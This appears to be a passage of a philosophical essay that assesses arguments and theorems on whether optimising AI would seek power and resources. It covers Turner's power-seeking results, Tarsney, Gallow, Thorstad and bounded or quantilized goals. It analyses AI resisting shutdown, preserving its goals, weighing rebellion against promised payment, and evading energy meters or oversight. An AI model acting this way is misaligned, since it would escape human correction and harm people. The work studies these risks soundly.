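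A version of Lewis Carroll's puzzle about logic, discussed in the encyclopedia, suggests that the machine need not value efficiency. If someone has ends but never applies means-ends reasoning to them, giving him the further end of being instrumentally rational won't help, because he won't apply means-ends reasoning to that end either. The tendency to take suitable means has to be part of how a system works, and can't just be another thing it wants. A paperclip machine without this tendency would be a poor optimiser, as a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is a poor thermometer. Calling the machine "poor" judges it by a standard, but doesn't imply that it has any reason to be a good optimiser or that the world would be better if it were.

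If this reply defines an optimiser as a system that chooses effective means, it can't tell us whether a particular AI is one. People smoke while wanting to be healthy, and an AI could be just as inconsistent. A forecaster also can't explain away every failure by saying that the AI didn't really have the goal or didn't see the opportunity. Korsgaard criticises this move in theories of human action, where it implies that nobody can ever fail, by their own lights, to choose effective means. In forecasting, it would mean that no behaviour could count as evidence against the forecast. We therefore need evidence of the AI's goal that doesn't come from the conduct we are trying to predict.

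Consistency also doesn't determine whether an agent will pursue its goal or give it up. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who intends to stay in power and believes he can do so only by killing a rival. He can make his attitudes consistent by planning the murder or by giving up power. Likewise, the paperclip machine could become consistent by giving up paperclips. The forecast therefore needs the further premise that the machine keeps its final goal. Bostrom argues for this premise on the grounds that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so a machine that judges everything by paperclips would judge giving them up to be a bad plan. He allows exceptions, such as an agent that adopts a new final goal of honouring its commitments so that others will trust it enough to make deals.

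### Heidegger's standing-reserve

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger raised a different doubt in his 1954 essay *The Question Concerning Technology*. He argued that we have to see the world in a particular way before we can treat a river as just a supply of power, and that people haven't always seen it that way.

Heidegger starts from the ordinary idea that technology is a means to human ends. He calls this correct but incomplete, because technology is also a way things show up for us. An old windmill turns when the wind blows and doesn't store its energy, whereas modern industry demands that nature supply energy people can extract and store, and aims at "the maximum yield at the minimum expense". Miners stockpile coal so that it is ready whenever a factory needs heat. An old wooden bridge joined the banks of the Rhine for centuries and left it a river, but a hydroelectric plant makes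 the Rhine a supplier of water power. Heidegger says that even as part of the landscape, the Rhine is there for the holiday industry to send tour groups to inspect.

Heidegger calls things that appear this way *standing-reserve*, meaning stock ready for further use. He calls the outlook itself *Gestell*, which translators render as "enframing". Plunkett (2024), in *Technology, Dwelling, and Nature as “Resource”*, explains that people have always used wind and rivers as resources, but in the modern outlook they are only resources, often for no particular purpose. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) gives the example of someone who can see a forest only as a supply of wood and no longer as sacred.

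Instrumental convergence looks much like a mathematical version of this outlook. It treats matter and energy as useful for almost any goal, so they count as resources before we know what anyone wants to do with them. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, a region where people live contributes to the machine's score, supplies it with resources, or doesn't matter to it. A follower of Heidegger could say that the model describes how industrial societies see the world rather than how minds in general must behave.

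If this criticism is right, it weakens the forecast most as a claim about every possible mind. A mind that saw the forest as sacred would leave it standing, and nothing in Heidegger's essay suggests that such a mind would have to be stupid. The criticism is less damaging if the forecast is only about the systems that companies are likely to build. Engineers who train a machine to raise a single score give it the outlook Heidegger describes, so a machine scored only on paperclips would treat the Rhine only as a source of cooling water and hydroelectric power.

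Farmers cleared most of Europe's forests long before anyone built a power station, and some of them believed in forest spirits. Seeing a forest as more than a resource protects it only if that counts for enough when somebody needs the wood. In the terms of Theorem 3, the forest's present state has to matter more to the system than what the timber would add. Heidegger would probably object that this makes sacredness one more quantity to weigh against timber. Somebody who holds a forest sacred may refuse to weigh it at all, and a machine that did the same wouldn't fit the model.

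Heidegger mainly fears that people will lose the ability to see things as anything but standing-reserve. He wasn't predicting that machines would dismantle the Earth, and he says the threat doesn't come in the first instance from lethal machines. He expects people to end up treating one another as standing-reserve too, and mentions the phrase "human resources" as a sign of it. His evidence for a historical change is a handful of contrasts like the one between the bridge and the dam. Plunkett, who is sympathetic, calls Heidegger's later writing metaphorical and unsystematic, and isn't certain that it contains one coherent argument. Heidegger's work supports the claim that the industrial outlook is optional better than it supports any claim about how an AI will behave.

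### What leaving matter alone requires

An optimiser compares plans, and leaving a hospital standing is one of them. It picks that plan only if the plan scores highest, so leaving matter alone needs explaining as much as converting it does. Critics sometimes treat leaving matter alone as the neutral expectation, which is reasonable for things that don't choose between plans, such as a stone, but not for an optimiser.

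The machine might leave the hospital standing for two reasons. It could rank keeping the hospital above demolishing it, perhaps because its developers managed to give it some concern for patients. Or demolition could use up more resources than the steel is worth to it. If the machine had no use for the steel and no concern for the hospital, even a tiny use of resources would be enough to deter it. Bostrom gives similar reasons why an AI without rivals might choose not to develop some technology. It may foresee no use for the technology, find that developing it would take too many resources, or have a final value that rules it out.

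Forecasters who expect restraint and those who expect demolition are therefore both making claims about the machine's goal or the trade-offs it faces. Neither group has to claim that the steel is better in one place than the other. The present arrangement of the Earth's matter is special to us because we live in it, but it has no advantage in a ranking that doesn't take it into account.

Both forecasts, however, assume that the machine's ranking covers the hospital. A route planner compares only journey times. However good it becomes at finding routes, it never compares a world with a hospital to a world with more paperclips, so it leaves the hospital alone even though it places no value on it and would lose nothing by destroying it. Critics therefore have more to gain from disputing the premise that a capable AI would rank states of the whole world than from disputing the word "better".

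## What the mathematical results on power and resources show

Suppose a capable AI does rank states of the whole world, but we know nothing about which states it ranks highly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares worked out what an optimiser does if extra resources would raise its score, but not how many goals this is true of. Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on instrumental convergence, tried to count those goals.

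In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) developed a formal theory of what optimal policies tend to have in common. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation, and it is optimal for a goal if no other policy achieves that goal better. LeCun and Zador had attributed fears about power-seeking machines to anthropomorphism. Turner and colleagues replied that the tendency to seek power comes from symmetries in the environment, so it doesn't require human-like instincts.

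### Three goals out of four

Suppose a machine controls the steel in a hospital's frame. It can either leave the steel there permanently or melt it and then make paperclips, rails or a ship's hull, which would also be permanent. Its goal depends only on the steel's final form. Since we don't know that goal, we give each of the four end states a score drawn independently from the same distribution, such as a random number between 0 and 1.

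Each end state has a one in four chance of getting the highest score. The machine preserves the hospital only if the hospital comes top, so

$$P(\text{melt}) = \frac{3}{4}$$

Melting the steel is the better choice for most goals, even if molten steel has no value in itself, because it leads to three of the four outcomes that might score highest.

Turner and colleagues count permutations so that they don't have to choose a distribution. Any four different scores, say 10, 6, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. The hospital gets the 10 in six of them, and the other 18 favour melting. More generally, suppose one action leads to a set of long-run outcomes that contains a copy of the set another action leads to. Turner and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on how the sets overlap, at least as many permutations of any goal favour the larger set as favour the smaller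 one.

These results apply mainly to shutdown. Designers often represent shutdown as a single state that the machine can never leave, whereas a running machine can reach many other states. In Pac-Man, for instance, a player who walks into a ghost reaches one "game over" screen, but a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of lasting outcomes. Most ways of scoring the outcomes therefore favour avoiding the ghost, though few resemble the game's real scoring.

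This result applies to a machine that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. A machine that maximised only its reward at the next moment would compare the hospital with a vat of molten steel and be equally likely to choose either.

Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state $s$, roughly as how well an agent there could do on average across many goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

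Here $R$ is a randomly drawn reward function, and $V^*_R(s)$ is the most reward the agent can collect starting from $s$. The discount rate $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for being in the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. With scores between 0 and 1, the preserved hospital has a power of 1/2, the average of one random score. The vat of molten steel has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three random scores.

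Power in this sense is different from holding resources such as steel or money. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others, and say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower other agents. In one of their examples, a robot crossing a room with a vase in it would tend not to smash the vase immediately, because that would reduce its options. If our machine could also wait, waiting would keep all four end states open, whereas melting would rule out the hospital. By the same mathematics, the machine would tend to leave the hospital alone for now and convert it eventually.

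### Agents that don't maximise

No real system finds the optimal policy for a complicated world. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called *retargetability*. A decision procedure takes a setting, such as a utility function, and produces a choice. It is retargetable from one set of outcomes, $A$, to another, $B$, if we can rearrange any setting that makes it choose $A$ so that it chooses $B$ instead.

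Suppose every setting that leads to $A$ has $n$ such rearrangements, and no two of these settings share one. Then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to $B$ as to $A$, because each setting that leads to $A$ has $n$ of its own that lead to $B$. For the hospital, $n$ is 3, because whenever the hospital has the top score, we can swap its score with that of the paperclips, the rails or the hull, and each swap makes the machine melt the steel.

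Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a simplified Pac-Man that has three outcomes: death, a cherry or an apple. If we assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 in all six possible orders, a maximiser survives in four of them. An agent that always chose the worst outcome would also survive in four, because death is the worst outcome in only two. An agent that picks at random survives two times in three. None of these agents needs to value survival, and only the maximiser is trying to get a good outcome.

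The exception is an agent that chooses death under every setting, which Turner and Tadepalli call "stubborn". It isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Developers are unlikely to produce such an agent, but it shows that nobody can derive the tendency from the environment alone.

Whether an agent tends to stay alive also depends on what we can retarget it towards. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five possible first moves, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose climbing down were the only way to stay alive. If we could retarget an agent only towards different moves, it would tend to choose one of the other four and die. If we could retarget it towards different final outcomes, it would tend to climb down, because more of those outcomes can be reached by surviving.

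An agent's competence also affects whether it tends to seek power. Far more screens are possible outside the game's first room than inside it, so an agent that we can retarget between final screens tends to leave. The 2015 learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the room, whatever we reward, so we can't retarget it to screens outside. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, searches much more widely, so we probably can retarget it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that advanced training would therefore tend to produce agents that seek power.

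Part of this is plausible, because customers want AI that can do many different tasks. But a system can be retargetable between tasks without being retargetable between permitted and forbidden ways of doing them. We might be able to direct an assistant to make paperclips, rails or hulls, while no instruction would make it demolish a hospital. Its choice to preserve things rather than melt them down would be as fixed as the choice of the agent that always dies, but it would benefit us. The theorem doesn't show whether developers know how to build such an assistant.

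Turner now thinks his early work misrepresented how training works. It treated a reward function as the agent's goal, but in training, rewards adjust a network's parameters, and the resulting system need not care about reward at all. In May 2023 he added a note to an early blog post about the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, saying its narrow technical claims were correct but the post was "practically irrelevant to alignment". He recommended the paper with Tadepalli as more realistic about rewards. That paper still relies on the assumption, labelled there as speculation, that different rewards would train different goals into an agent.

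### How to count outcomes

The figure of three quarters depends on how we describe the end states. Suppose the machine can also choose among a hundred paint colours for the preserved hospital, and we count each colour as a separate end state. There are now 103 end states, only three of which involve melting the steel. With independent scores, the share of goals that favour melting falls from 75% to about 3%, although nothing about the steel has changed.

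Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, turns this into an objection to the shutdown result. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the machine does harmless things such as counting sheep. The machine can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything outside, so the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. If that is right, we could make AI safe by offering it a Dreamland. If a sophisticated machine would instead recognise that all these states are much the same, then the number of states isn't a good guide to what it will do.

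There are vastly more ways to arrange a hospital's atoms than there are ways that leave a working hospital, in any colour. A defender could argue from this that most goals favour demolition, but that conclusion requires scoring each arrangement independently. Nearly all the goals produced this way would look like noise, and might rank one heap of iron far above another that differed by a single atom. A paperclip machine's goal is different, because it gives almost the same score to a world with a million clips as to one with a million and one, and ignores nearly every other detail.

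Resources could be more or less useful for goals with that kind of structure than for random goals. Many simple goals are to make as much as possible of some product, and steel or energy helps with most of them, but many others are to have a particular thing in a particular place. We can't find out which kind is more common by rearranging scores.

Thorstad also argues that the number of permutations of an agent's values that favour an outcome doesn't show how likely that outcome is. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who would rather rob her, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more permutations that favour crime without making him more likely to commit a crime. He thinks the same holds for an AI that learns values in a reasonably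 well-chosen environment.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this, writing that some permutations may be likelier than others in practice because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that the bad ones may be hard to avoid. Thorstad's example shows that counting permutations can't replace a theory of how systems acquire values. But Thorstad assumes that an AI's moral education would go roughly as well as his own did. MIRI disputes that assumption, and a theorem about permutations can't settle the disagreement.

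### What free options are worth

More steel, energy or money usually gives an agent more plans to choose from. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October 2026 analysis of ways AI might lead to extinction or a permanent loss of human control, state exactly what follows. Let $\Pi_1$ be the policies available to a system now, and $\Pi_2$ a larger set that includes them all. Let $V(\pi)$ be the expected value of a policy by the system's own standard. If the old policies remain available and keep their values, then

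$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi_2} V(\pi) \geq \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_1} V(\pi)$$

The symbol $\sup$ stands for the best attainable value, or the limit that the policies approach if none reaches it. Suppose the paperclip machine's best plan makes a million clips, and the machine then gets a second furnace. Its best plan now makes at least a million, because the machine can leave the second furnace unused.

This holds for every goal, but it implies very little. The best value may not go up, and a real system might use its new options badly. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that getting a resource may take time, change the environment or provoke a response. If the machine must stop work for a week to fetch the furnace, or if its owners switch it off for trying, the plan of making a million clips may no longer be available, in which case the inequality doesn't apply.

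Gallow, whose billionaire example makes a similar point, also questions the reply that such costs would be small for a superintelligence. A cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling it small assumes something about the agent's desires. This is a fair warning, but it applies to only some costs. Whether the machine minds interrupting its work depends on its goal, but the energy needed to haul steel is an engineering question.

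In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney proves a stronger result for one kind of power. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of *lotteries* (probability distributions over final outcomes) it can bring about. Suppose a machine with a small budget can give any one of three outcomes a probability of 0.5 and the other two 0.25 each. With a large budget, it can give any one of them 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. With either budget, it can also choose among its options at random.

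A machine that values only one outcome, at 1, gets an expected utility of 0.8 with the large budget and 0.5 with the small one. A machine that values two of the outcomes equally and the third less gets 0.9 with the large budget and 0.75 with the small one. The large budget is strictly better for every expected-utility maximiser that isn't completely indifferent between the outcomes, because it extends the machine's control in every direction. Such a machine would accept a small enough loss or risk to get the large budget.

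This is the best mathematical support for the idea that general-purpose resources are useful for almost any goal. It doesn't depend on counting goals, so Dreamland is no objection to it. But it applies only if the resource extends control in every direction. Tarsney says that treating money, energy or computing power this way involves "quite a bit of idealization", and that real choices usually open some possibilities while closing others.

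### What randomly drawn desires favour

Gallow tests instrumental convergence by imagining a superintelligence called Sia with desires drawn at random. Averaged over the possible draws, Sia likes every possible world equally, and we can't infer from how much it likes one world how much it likes any other. Sia can also care about how it gets to an outcome. If it loves calculating digits of pi, for example, it may prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to take people's atoms. Gallow criticises earlier theorems for leaving such preferences out.

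If Sia makes a single choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, it is somewhat more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance. A gamble's value is an average over many possible results, so an act with a certain result is more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's illustrations with three acts, the probabilities of choosing each are 38%, 33% and 29%.

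It isn't clear that this favours seizing resources. Sia may find it hard to predict what it would do with a better mind or new technology, and people might resist in unpredictable ways. In both cases, seizing resources leaves more to chance than not seizing them.

Gallow does find a bias towards keeping desires. Suppose Sia can either keep its present desires and choose between $a$ and $b$ later, or take on new desires that will make it choose $a$. Keeping its desires leaves two possible results, and changing them leaves one. If all three results are equally likely to be its favourite, Sia keeps its desires two times out of three.

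A similar calculation shows that Sia favours acts that lead to further choices. Suppose that each day it can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize the next day. Sia will probably wait on the first day, since only one of the many prizes is available then. This has the same structure as the hospital case, so Gallow and Turner agree about the mathematics.

Researchers disagree about what to infer from the mathematical results. Gallow imagines that an AI called Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so Sia is more likely to play than to take the safe option. An AI can therefore be biased towards having choices without being biased towards staying alive.

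The example is sound but contrived, because staying safe in it means making no more choices, whereas a machine that survives in the real world normally keeps making them. The more important lesson for resource conversion is that we need to know what a particular acquisition would make possible. Gallow adds that a world without people might offer Sia fewer choices, since other agents tend to create decisions. That may be true of conversation and trade, but a machine with a whole planet's matter to arrange would still have many decisions to make.

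Gallow concludes that random desires don't produce a general bias towards resources, and that the biases they do produce give at best weak support for expecting a catastrophe. This weakens the argument that an AI would seek resources even if we knew nothing about its goal. It weakens forecasts about machines that want as much as possible of something less, because choosing desires at random, as Gallow does, almost never produces such a goal.

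### Power without a common scale

Tarsney proves that no measure of power lets us always predict that an agent, such as an AI, will choose whichever of two options gives it more power. This holds if we know only that the agent has some preferences and that they could be anything.

Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. The expected scores depend on the goal:

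| Goal | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes score 1 and one scores 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome scores 1 and three score 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that dislikes only one outcome wants protection against it, while an agent that likes only one outcome wants the best chance of getting it. If we don't know which kind of agent we have, we can't say which option it would think gives it more power, so we can't predict its choice from a general desire for power.

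The difficulty mostly disappears for an agent that could get nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power is close to ideal for the agent whether it wants to avoid one outcome or secure another. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be more predictive for an AI with a good chance of controlling everything than for one of many competing agents. Even an AI with that chance might not take it if its prospects were already very good or the attempt had too many drawbacks.

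The forecast is thus most reliable in the situation that Yudkowsky and Bostrom worry about, and least reliable for the agents that companies deploy today. It covers only what a maximiser with such an opportunity would prefer, not whether any AI will get the opportunity.

In Tarsney's sense of power, one agent can also gain power without anyone else losing any. If friends ordering a pizza would each accept whatever toppings another suggested, each of them has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. Once they want different toppings and stop giving way, one person's power limits another's. People would not give way over the food and air they need to live. If an AI's plans required those, its power and ours would conflict, but the theorems don't show that its plans would require them.

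### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that writers on the subject often run together:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would increase the chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

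He accepts that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent can pursue money all its life and still be far from willing to do anything to get it. Establishing Catastrophic Goal Pursuit would require showing that AIs will have no such scruples, or only very weak ones.

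Thorstad finds no good argument in Turner's theorems that an optimising AI would convert the resources humans depend on. An agent that seeks power in their sense is trying to put itself in a better position to achieve its goals, and those goals might include benefiting people or saving whales. The results about shutdown don't support the claim either, because they concern whether a machine would let us stop it, not whether it would do anything we would need to stop.

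Thorstad also considers the informal argument that developers will give AIs the wrong goals by accident. Some trained systems have picked up odd goals. One was meant to open chests but learned to collect keys, and kept collecting them while ignoring the chests. He thinks such mistakes will become rarer and milder in systems trained on most of human knowledge. He asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether, if told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would give everybody tumours for research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

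The refusal is good evidence that the model understood what people would want. It is weaker evidence of what an agent would do during a long task with real resources within reach, since a system can describe a rule correctly and still break it. Thorstad shows that the arguments he examines don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but it could still be true. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

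### Whether the danger lies in the plans

Some people who expect a catastrophe think this attention to goals is unnecessary. In 2023 Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked readers to imagine picking a plan at random from all possible plans that would achieve something superhumanly difficult, such as inventing a way to run fast copies of human brains on computers. Shorter plans would be more likely to be picked. Bensinger thinks carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone. In his view the danger comes from the work such a task involves, so we needn't assume the AI has sinister motives.

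The idea is somewhat persuasive. A project like that might need enormous laboratories, a lot of energy and protection from interference. Most ways of getting these would disturb people, and there is no particular reason why a plan chosen only for its success would include the extra steps needed to keep them safe.

Turner later wrote an essay against the view that the danger lies in "plan-space" itself. He points out that instrumental convergence is a claim about most *goals*, while Bensinger's claim is about most *successful plans*. Turner argues that both depend on the AI's "psychology", his term for anything that affects how it computes its next action. To say what most plans are like, we have to decide how likely each plan is. Bensinger's choice to favour short plans therefore already assumes something about how an AI selects them. An AI with an aversion to lying, for example, would select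 different plans.

Turner accepts that reality determines which plans are possible and how well they work. Let $\Pi$ be all the plans within an AI's reach and $\Pi_{\text{safe}}$ those that meet a correct standard of safety. The price of safety, which alignment researchers call the *alignment tax*, is then

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} P(\text{success} \mid \pi) - \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{safe}}} P(\text{success} \mid \pi)$$

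If the best plan overall has a 90% chance of success and the best safe plan has an 85% chance, choosing the safe plan lowers the chance of success by five percentage points. The size of that gap depends on the world, but the choice between the plans depends on the AI. An AI that cares only about success will choose the plan with the 90% chance, while one with a firm rule against harming people will choose the safe plan. The danger would lie entirely in the task only if no safe plan could succeed at all.

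One reader of the essay defended Bensinger with a comparison from physics. If two containers of gas are connected by an open door and somebody slides it shut, each side will hold close to half the particles. We can explain this without describing how the person moved the door, because almost all arrangements of the particles are nearly even. In principle, a device could track the particles and open and close the door quickly enough to trap most of them on one side, but nobody closes doors that way, so the count of arrangements is a good explanation. By the same reasoning, AIs may choose deadly plans simply because most successful plans are deadly.

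The reader left open whether AI resembles the gas, and there is reason to doubt it. Developers try to sort the plans by training their systems to avoid harm and testing them. Language models also learn to plan from human writing, so their plans are nothing like a random sample of short texts. But if developers reward success much more effectively than they detect harm, their sorting may remove few of the dangerous plans. Turner himself allows that one could reasonably conjecture that optimising hard for success produces systems that choose dangerous plans, largely because there are so many.

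I expect both men would accept that conjecture as meaningful. But it is a conjecture about training, and Turner is right that nobody can establish it by looking at the plans alone.

### Which part is mathematics

A proof that AIs converge on seeking resources has to assume something about how they choose, because the stubborn agent is a counterexample to the unconditional claim. Mathematicians have proved two conditional results. If a system chooses between outcomes in a way that we can retarget, then under most rearrangements of its goal it favours whichever action leads to more outcomes. If a system maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent, it prefers a resource that extends its control in every direction, provided it gives up little enough to get it. Both results are correct, and neither relies on human appetites or on the idea that unused matter is wasted.

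To forecast what would happen to the hospital from the mathematical results, we need to know how the AI selects its plans, which goals its training is likely to produce, and how strongly it objects to harming people. These are assumptions about minds, and evidence for them has to come from studying actual systems. The forecast still depends, too, on what the AI would gain from the steel and what it would use up in taking it.

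The list of outcomes can still reflect a human-centred idea. Paperclips, rails and hulls looked like three different results because people use them for different things, while a hospital with green walls and one with blue walls looked like the same result. Another mind might group outcomes differently, which would change the count. Someone who says that most goals favour conversion therefore has to explain why these are the right outcomes to count.

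## Goals that would leave most matter alone

Some goals give a machine no use for the hospital's steel, while others give it a reason to leave the steel alone even though it would help. Five properties of a goal can have one of these effects:

- The goal may be satiable. A machine that has to fill an order for 1,000 one-gram paperclips needs a kilogram of steel, and the hospital's 500 tonnes wouldn't make the order any more complete.
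- The machine may discount the future heavily. If a clip made next year is worth almost nothing to it today, it won't spend this year building a mine.
- Its concern may stop at a particular place or task. A controller that cares only about the temperature inside one greenhouse gains nothing from a second greenhouse.
- It may follow rules about conduct as well as pursuing outcomes. A purchasing system might want as much steel as possible and still never take any without the owner's consent.
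- It may have several goals that check one another. A machine that wants paperclips, but also wants sick people to have somewhere to go, loses something when it demolishes the hospital.

A narrow goal protects people less than it seems to, because an AI can still use unlimited resources to pursue it. Minsky's hypothetical theorem prover has only one mathematical problem to solve and still takes over the Earth. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes a milder case in which an AI runs an electricity grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only town A during certain storms. That is bad for town B, but it threatens nobody else unless the AI also tries to gain power, for instance by hacking into more computers to plan its deliveries. Carlsmith thinks an AI could in principle plan cleverly for town A without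 ever considering such a step, but he suspects it would be "a delicate dance" to train a system that keeps overlooking the step despite understanding the world well enough to see that it would work.

### An order for exactly 1,000 paperclips

Suppose the machine scores 1 if it delivers exactly 1,000 clips and 0 otherwise. Extra steel could still raise its expected score, even though extra clips would spoil the order, because the machine can't be certain of success and its expected score is its probability of success. If it makes, counts and posts the clips, that probability is 0.999. If it also took the hospital's steel and electricity, it could build more counting machines and a spare production line, which would raise the probability to 0.9999.

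The standard reply to the hope that satiable goals are safe is that a maximiser with a bounded goal can still favour endless checking and safeguarding. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) illustrates this with the enchanted broom that Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron. If the broom maximises its expected score, it will use any spare resources to become surer that the cauldron is full, even when it is already 99.9% sure. In an example from MIRI, an AI keeps defending its red car against anyone with blue paint.

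Whether a gain of 0.0009 justifies taking the hospital depends on what counts as a loss for the machine. Saving electricity has no value to it in itself, because it has no other project that needs the electricity. If taking the hospital doesn't lower its score, a gain of 0.0009 is enough, and so is one in a billion.

One thing that could lower its score is getting caught. Let $q$ be the chance that somebody switches the machine off for attacking the hospital before it has delivered the clips. Attacking is worthwhile only if

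$$0.9999\,(1-q) > 0.999$$

which requires $q$ to be below about 0.0009, or one in 1,100. A machine that its owners could easily stop would do better to post the clips. But this protects the hospital only while people can stop the machine.

Developers could also make the goal penalise energy use, for example by deducting 0.00001 points for every kilowatt-hour. Improving the score from 0.999 to 0.9999 would then justify using at most 90 kilowatt-hours, roughly the energy in nine litres of diesel and too little to demolish a hospital. The next improvement, to 0.99999, would justify only 9. However many safeguards the machine thinks of, it can gain at most 0.001 beyond the original 0.999, so it will never use more than 100 kilowatt-hours on them in total.

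This is a good answer to the worry about endless checking, and it doesn't require the machine to care about hospitals. But the penalty applies only to what the developers thought to measure. If they meter only the machine's own electricity, it could persuade a demolition company to do the work, or build a second machine that isn't on the meter. If they set the penalty too high, the machine won't make any clips.

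A deadline would help too. A machine whose goal is met when the customer signs for a parcel of paperclips has no reason to guard the clips afterwards, as it would if its goal required them to exist forever.

### When each extra dollar matters less

Some goals have no fixed target, but each extra unit of resources contributes less to them than the one before. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that an AI's decision to attack people would depend on how it rated cooperation against a successful attack and a failed one. He suggested that if nobody could build robustly safe AI, people might still reduce the danger by building systems whose demand for resources was easy to satisfy.

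*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) works out a version of this idea, using an AI whose utility depends on its wealth $w$ in dollars:

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w}$$

With $100 this AI has 63% of the most utility that money can bring it, and with $500 it has more than 99%. Suppose it thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe and would otherwise leave it with nothing. Suppose it also thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it for cooperating. An offer of $394 is then enough, because

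$$0.51\,(1 - e^{-3.94}) \approx 0.5001 > 0.5$$

Spread over time, that is about ten cents a day. An AI that valued every dollar equally would want more than half the universe, even if it trusted people completely.

This AI cooperates only while it thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win a rebellion. If it were 99.99% sure of winning and 99.9% sure of being paid, it would rebel, because no payment could make up for the 0.0009 difference in probability. *Risk-Averse AIs* accepts this, and recommends the approach mainly for AIs that are not yet so powerful. Making an AI too easy to satisfy can also cause trouble. If the 0.01 in the formula were 1, the AI would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of $394.

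A satiable goal can also be large. An order for three trillion clips would take three million tonnes of steel. A machine that wants very few clips might still want an army if it expected a rival to destroy the clips.

### Payoffs fifty years away

Suppose the machine has a yearly discount factor of 0.9, so that a clip made a year from now is worth 0.9 of a clip made today, and a clip made in two years is worth 0.81. For a clip made in 50 years, the figure is

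$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$$

or about 0.5% of its present value. A project that costs a million clips today and pays nothing for 50 years would have to return about 194 million. The nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so this machine would have no reason to send anything there.

Discounting does less to restrain investments that grow quickly. A yearly discount factor of 0.9 rules out only investments that grow by less than about 11% a year. If the machine's factories doubled in number every year, the discounted value of their output would still rise by 80% a year ($2 \times 0.9 = 1.8$), so the machine would keep building.

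Heavy discounting of the future could lead an AI to leave distant galaxies alone, but it wouldn't protect a hospital, whose steel the AI could be using next week. The AI would rather take nearby matter, which is where people live, than wait for a shipment from an asteroid. Heavy discounting could therefore make the Earth a more attractive source of material.

### Stopping at good enough

The machine with the order for 1,000 clips kept checking because it was looking for the best plan. A machine that satisfices in Simon's sense accepts any plan that passes a threshold. If the threshold is a 0.999 probability of success, the ordinary plan passes, and the machine has no reason to seek 0.9999. Satisficing has to be how the machine chooses a plan, not just part of its target, because a machine that maximises the probability of delivering a good enough order is still a maximiser.

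The known weakness of satisficing is that a destructive plan can also meet the threshold, as one did in the Bit Universe. Whether the hospital survives therefore depends on which acceptable plan the machine finds first. Developers could make it try familiar plans that use few resources before unusual ones. That would probably work for making paperclips, but there is no familiar plan for a task nobody has done.

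In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed another kind of limited optimiser, the *quantilizer*. MIRI introduced her paper with the example of a system that has to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A maximiser would pick the most profitable plan, even if that plan made money by crashing the market. A quantilizer starts from the plans that, say, an ordinary human trader might follow, each with its usual probability. It ranks them by expected profit, keeps the best fraction $q$, and picks one of those at random in proportion to the original probabilities. If $D(a)$ is the usual probability of plan $a$, the quantilizer's probability is

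$$Q(a) = \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

for plans clearly inside the top fraction, and zero for those clearly outside it. No plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. If one human plan in a million would crash the market, a quantilizer that samples from the best 1% picks such a plan at most once in 10,000 times. A maximiser would pick it every time if it were the most profitable.

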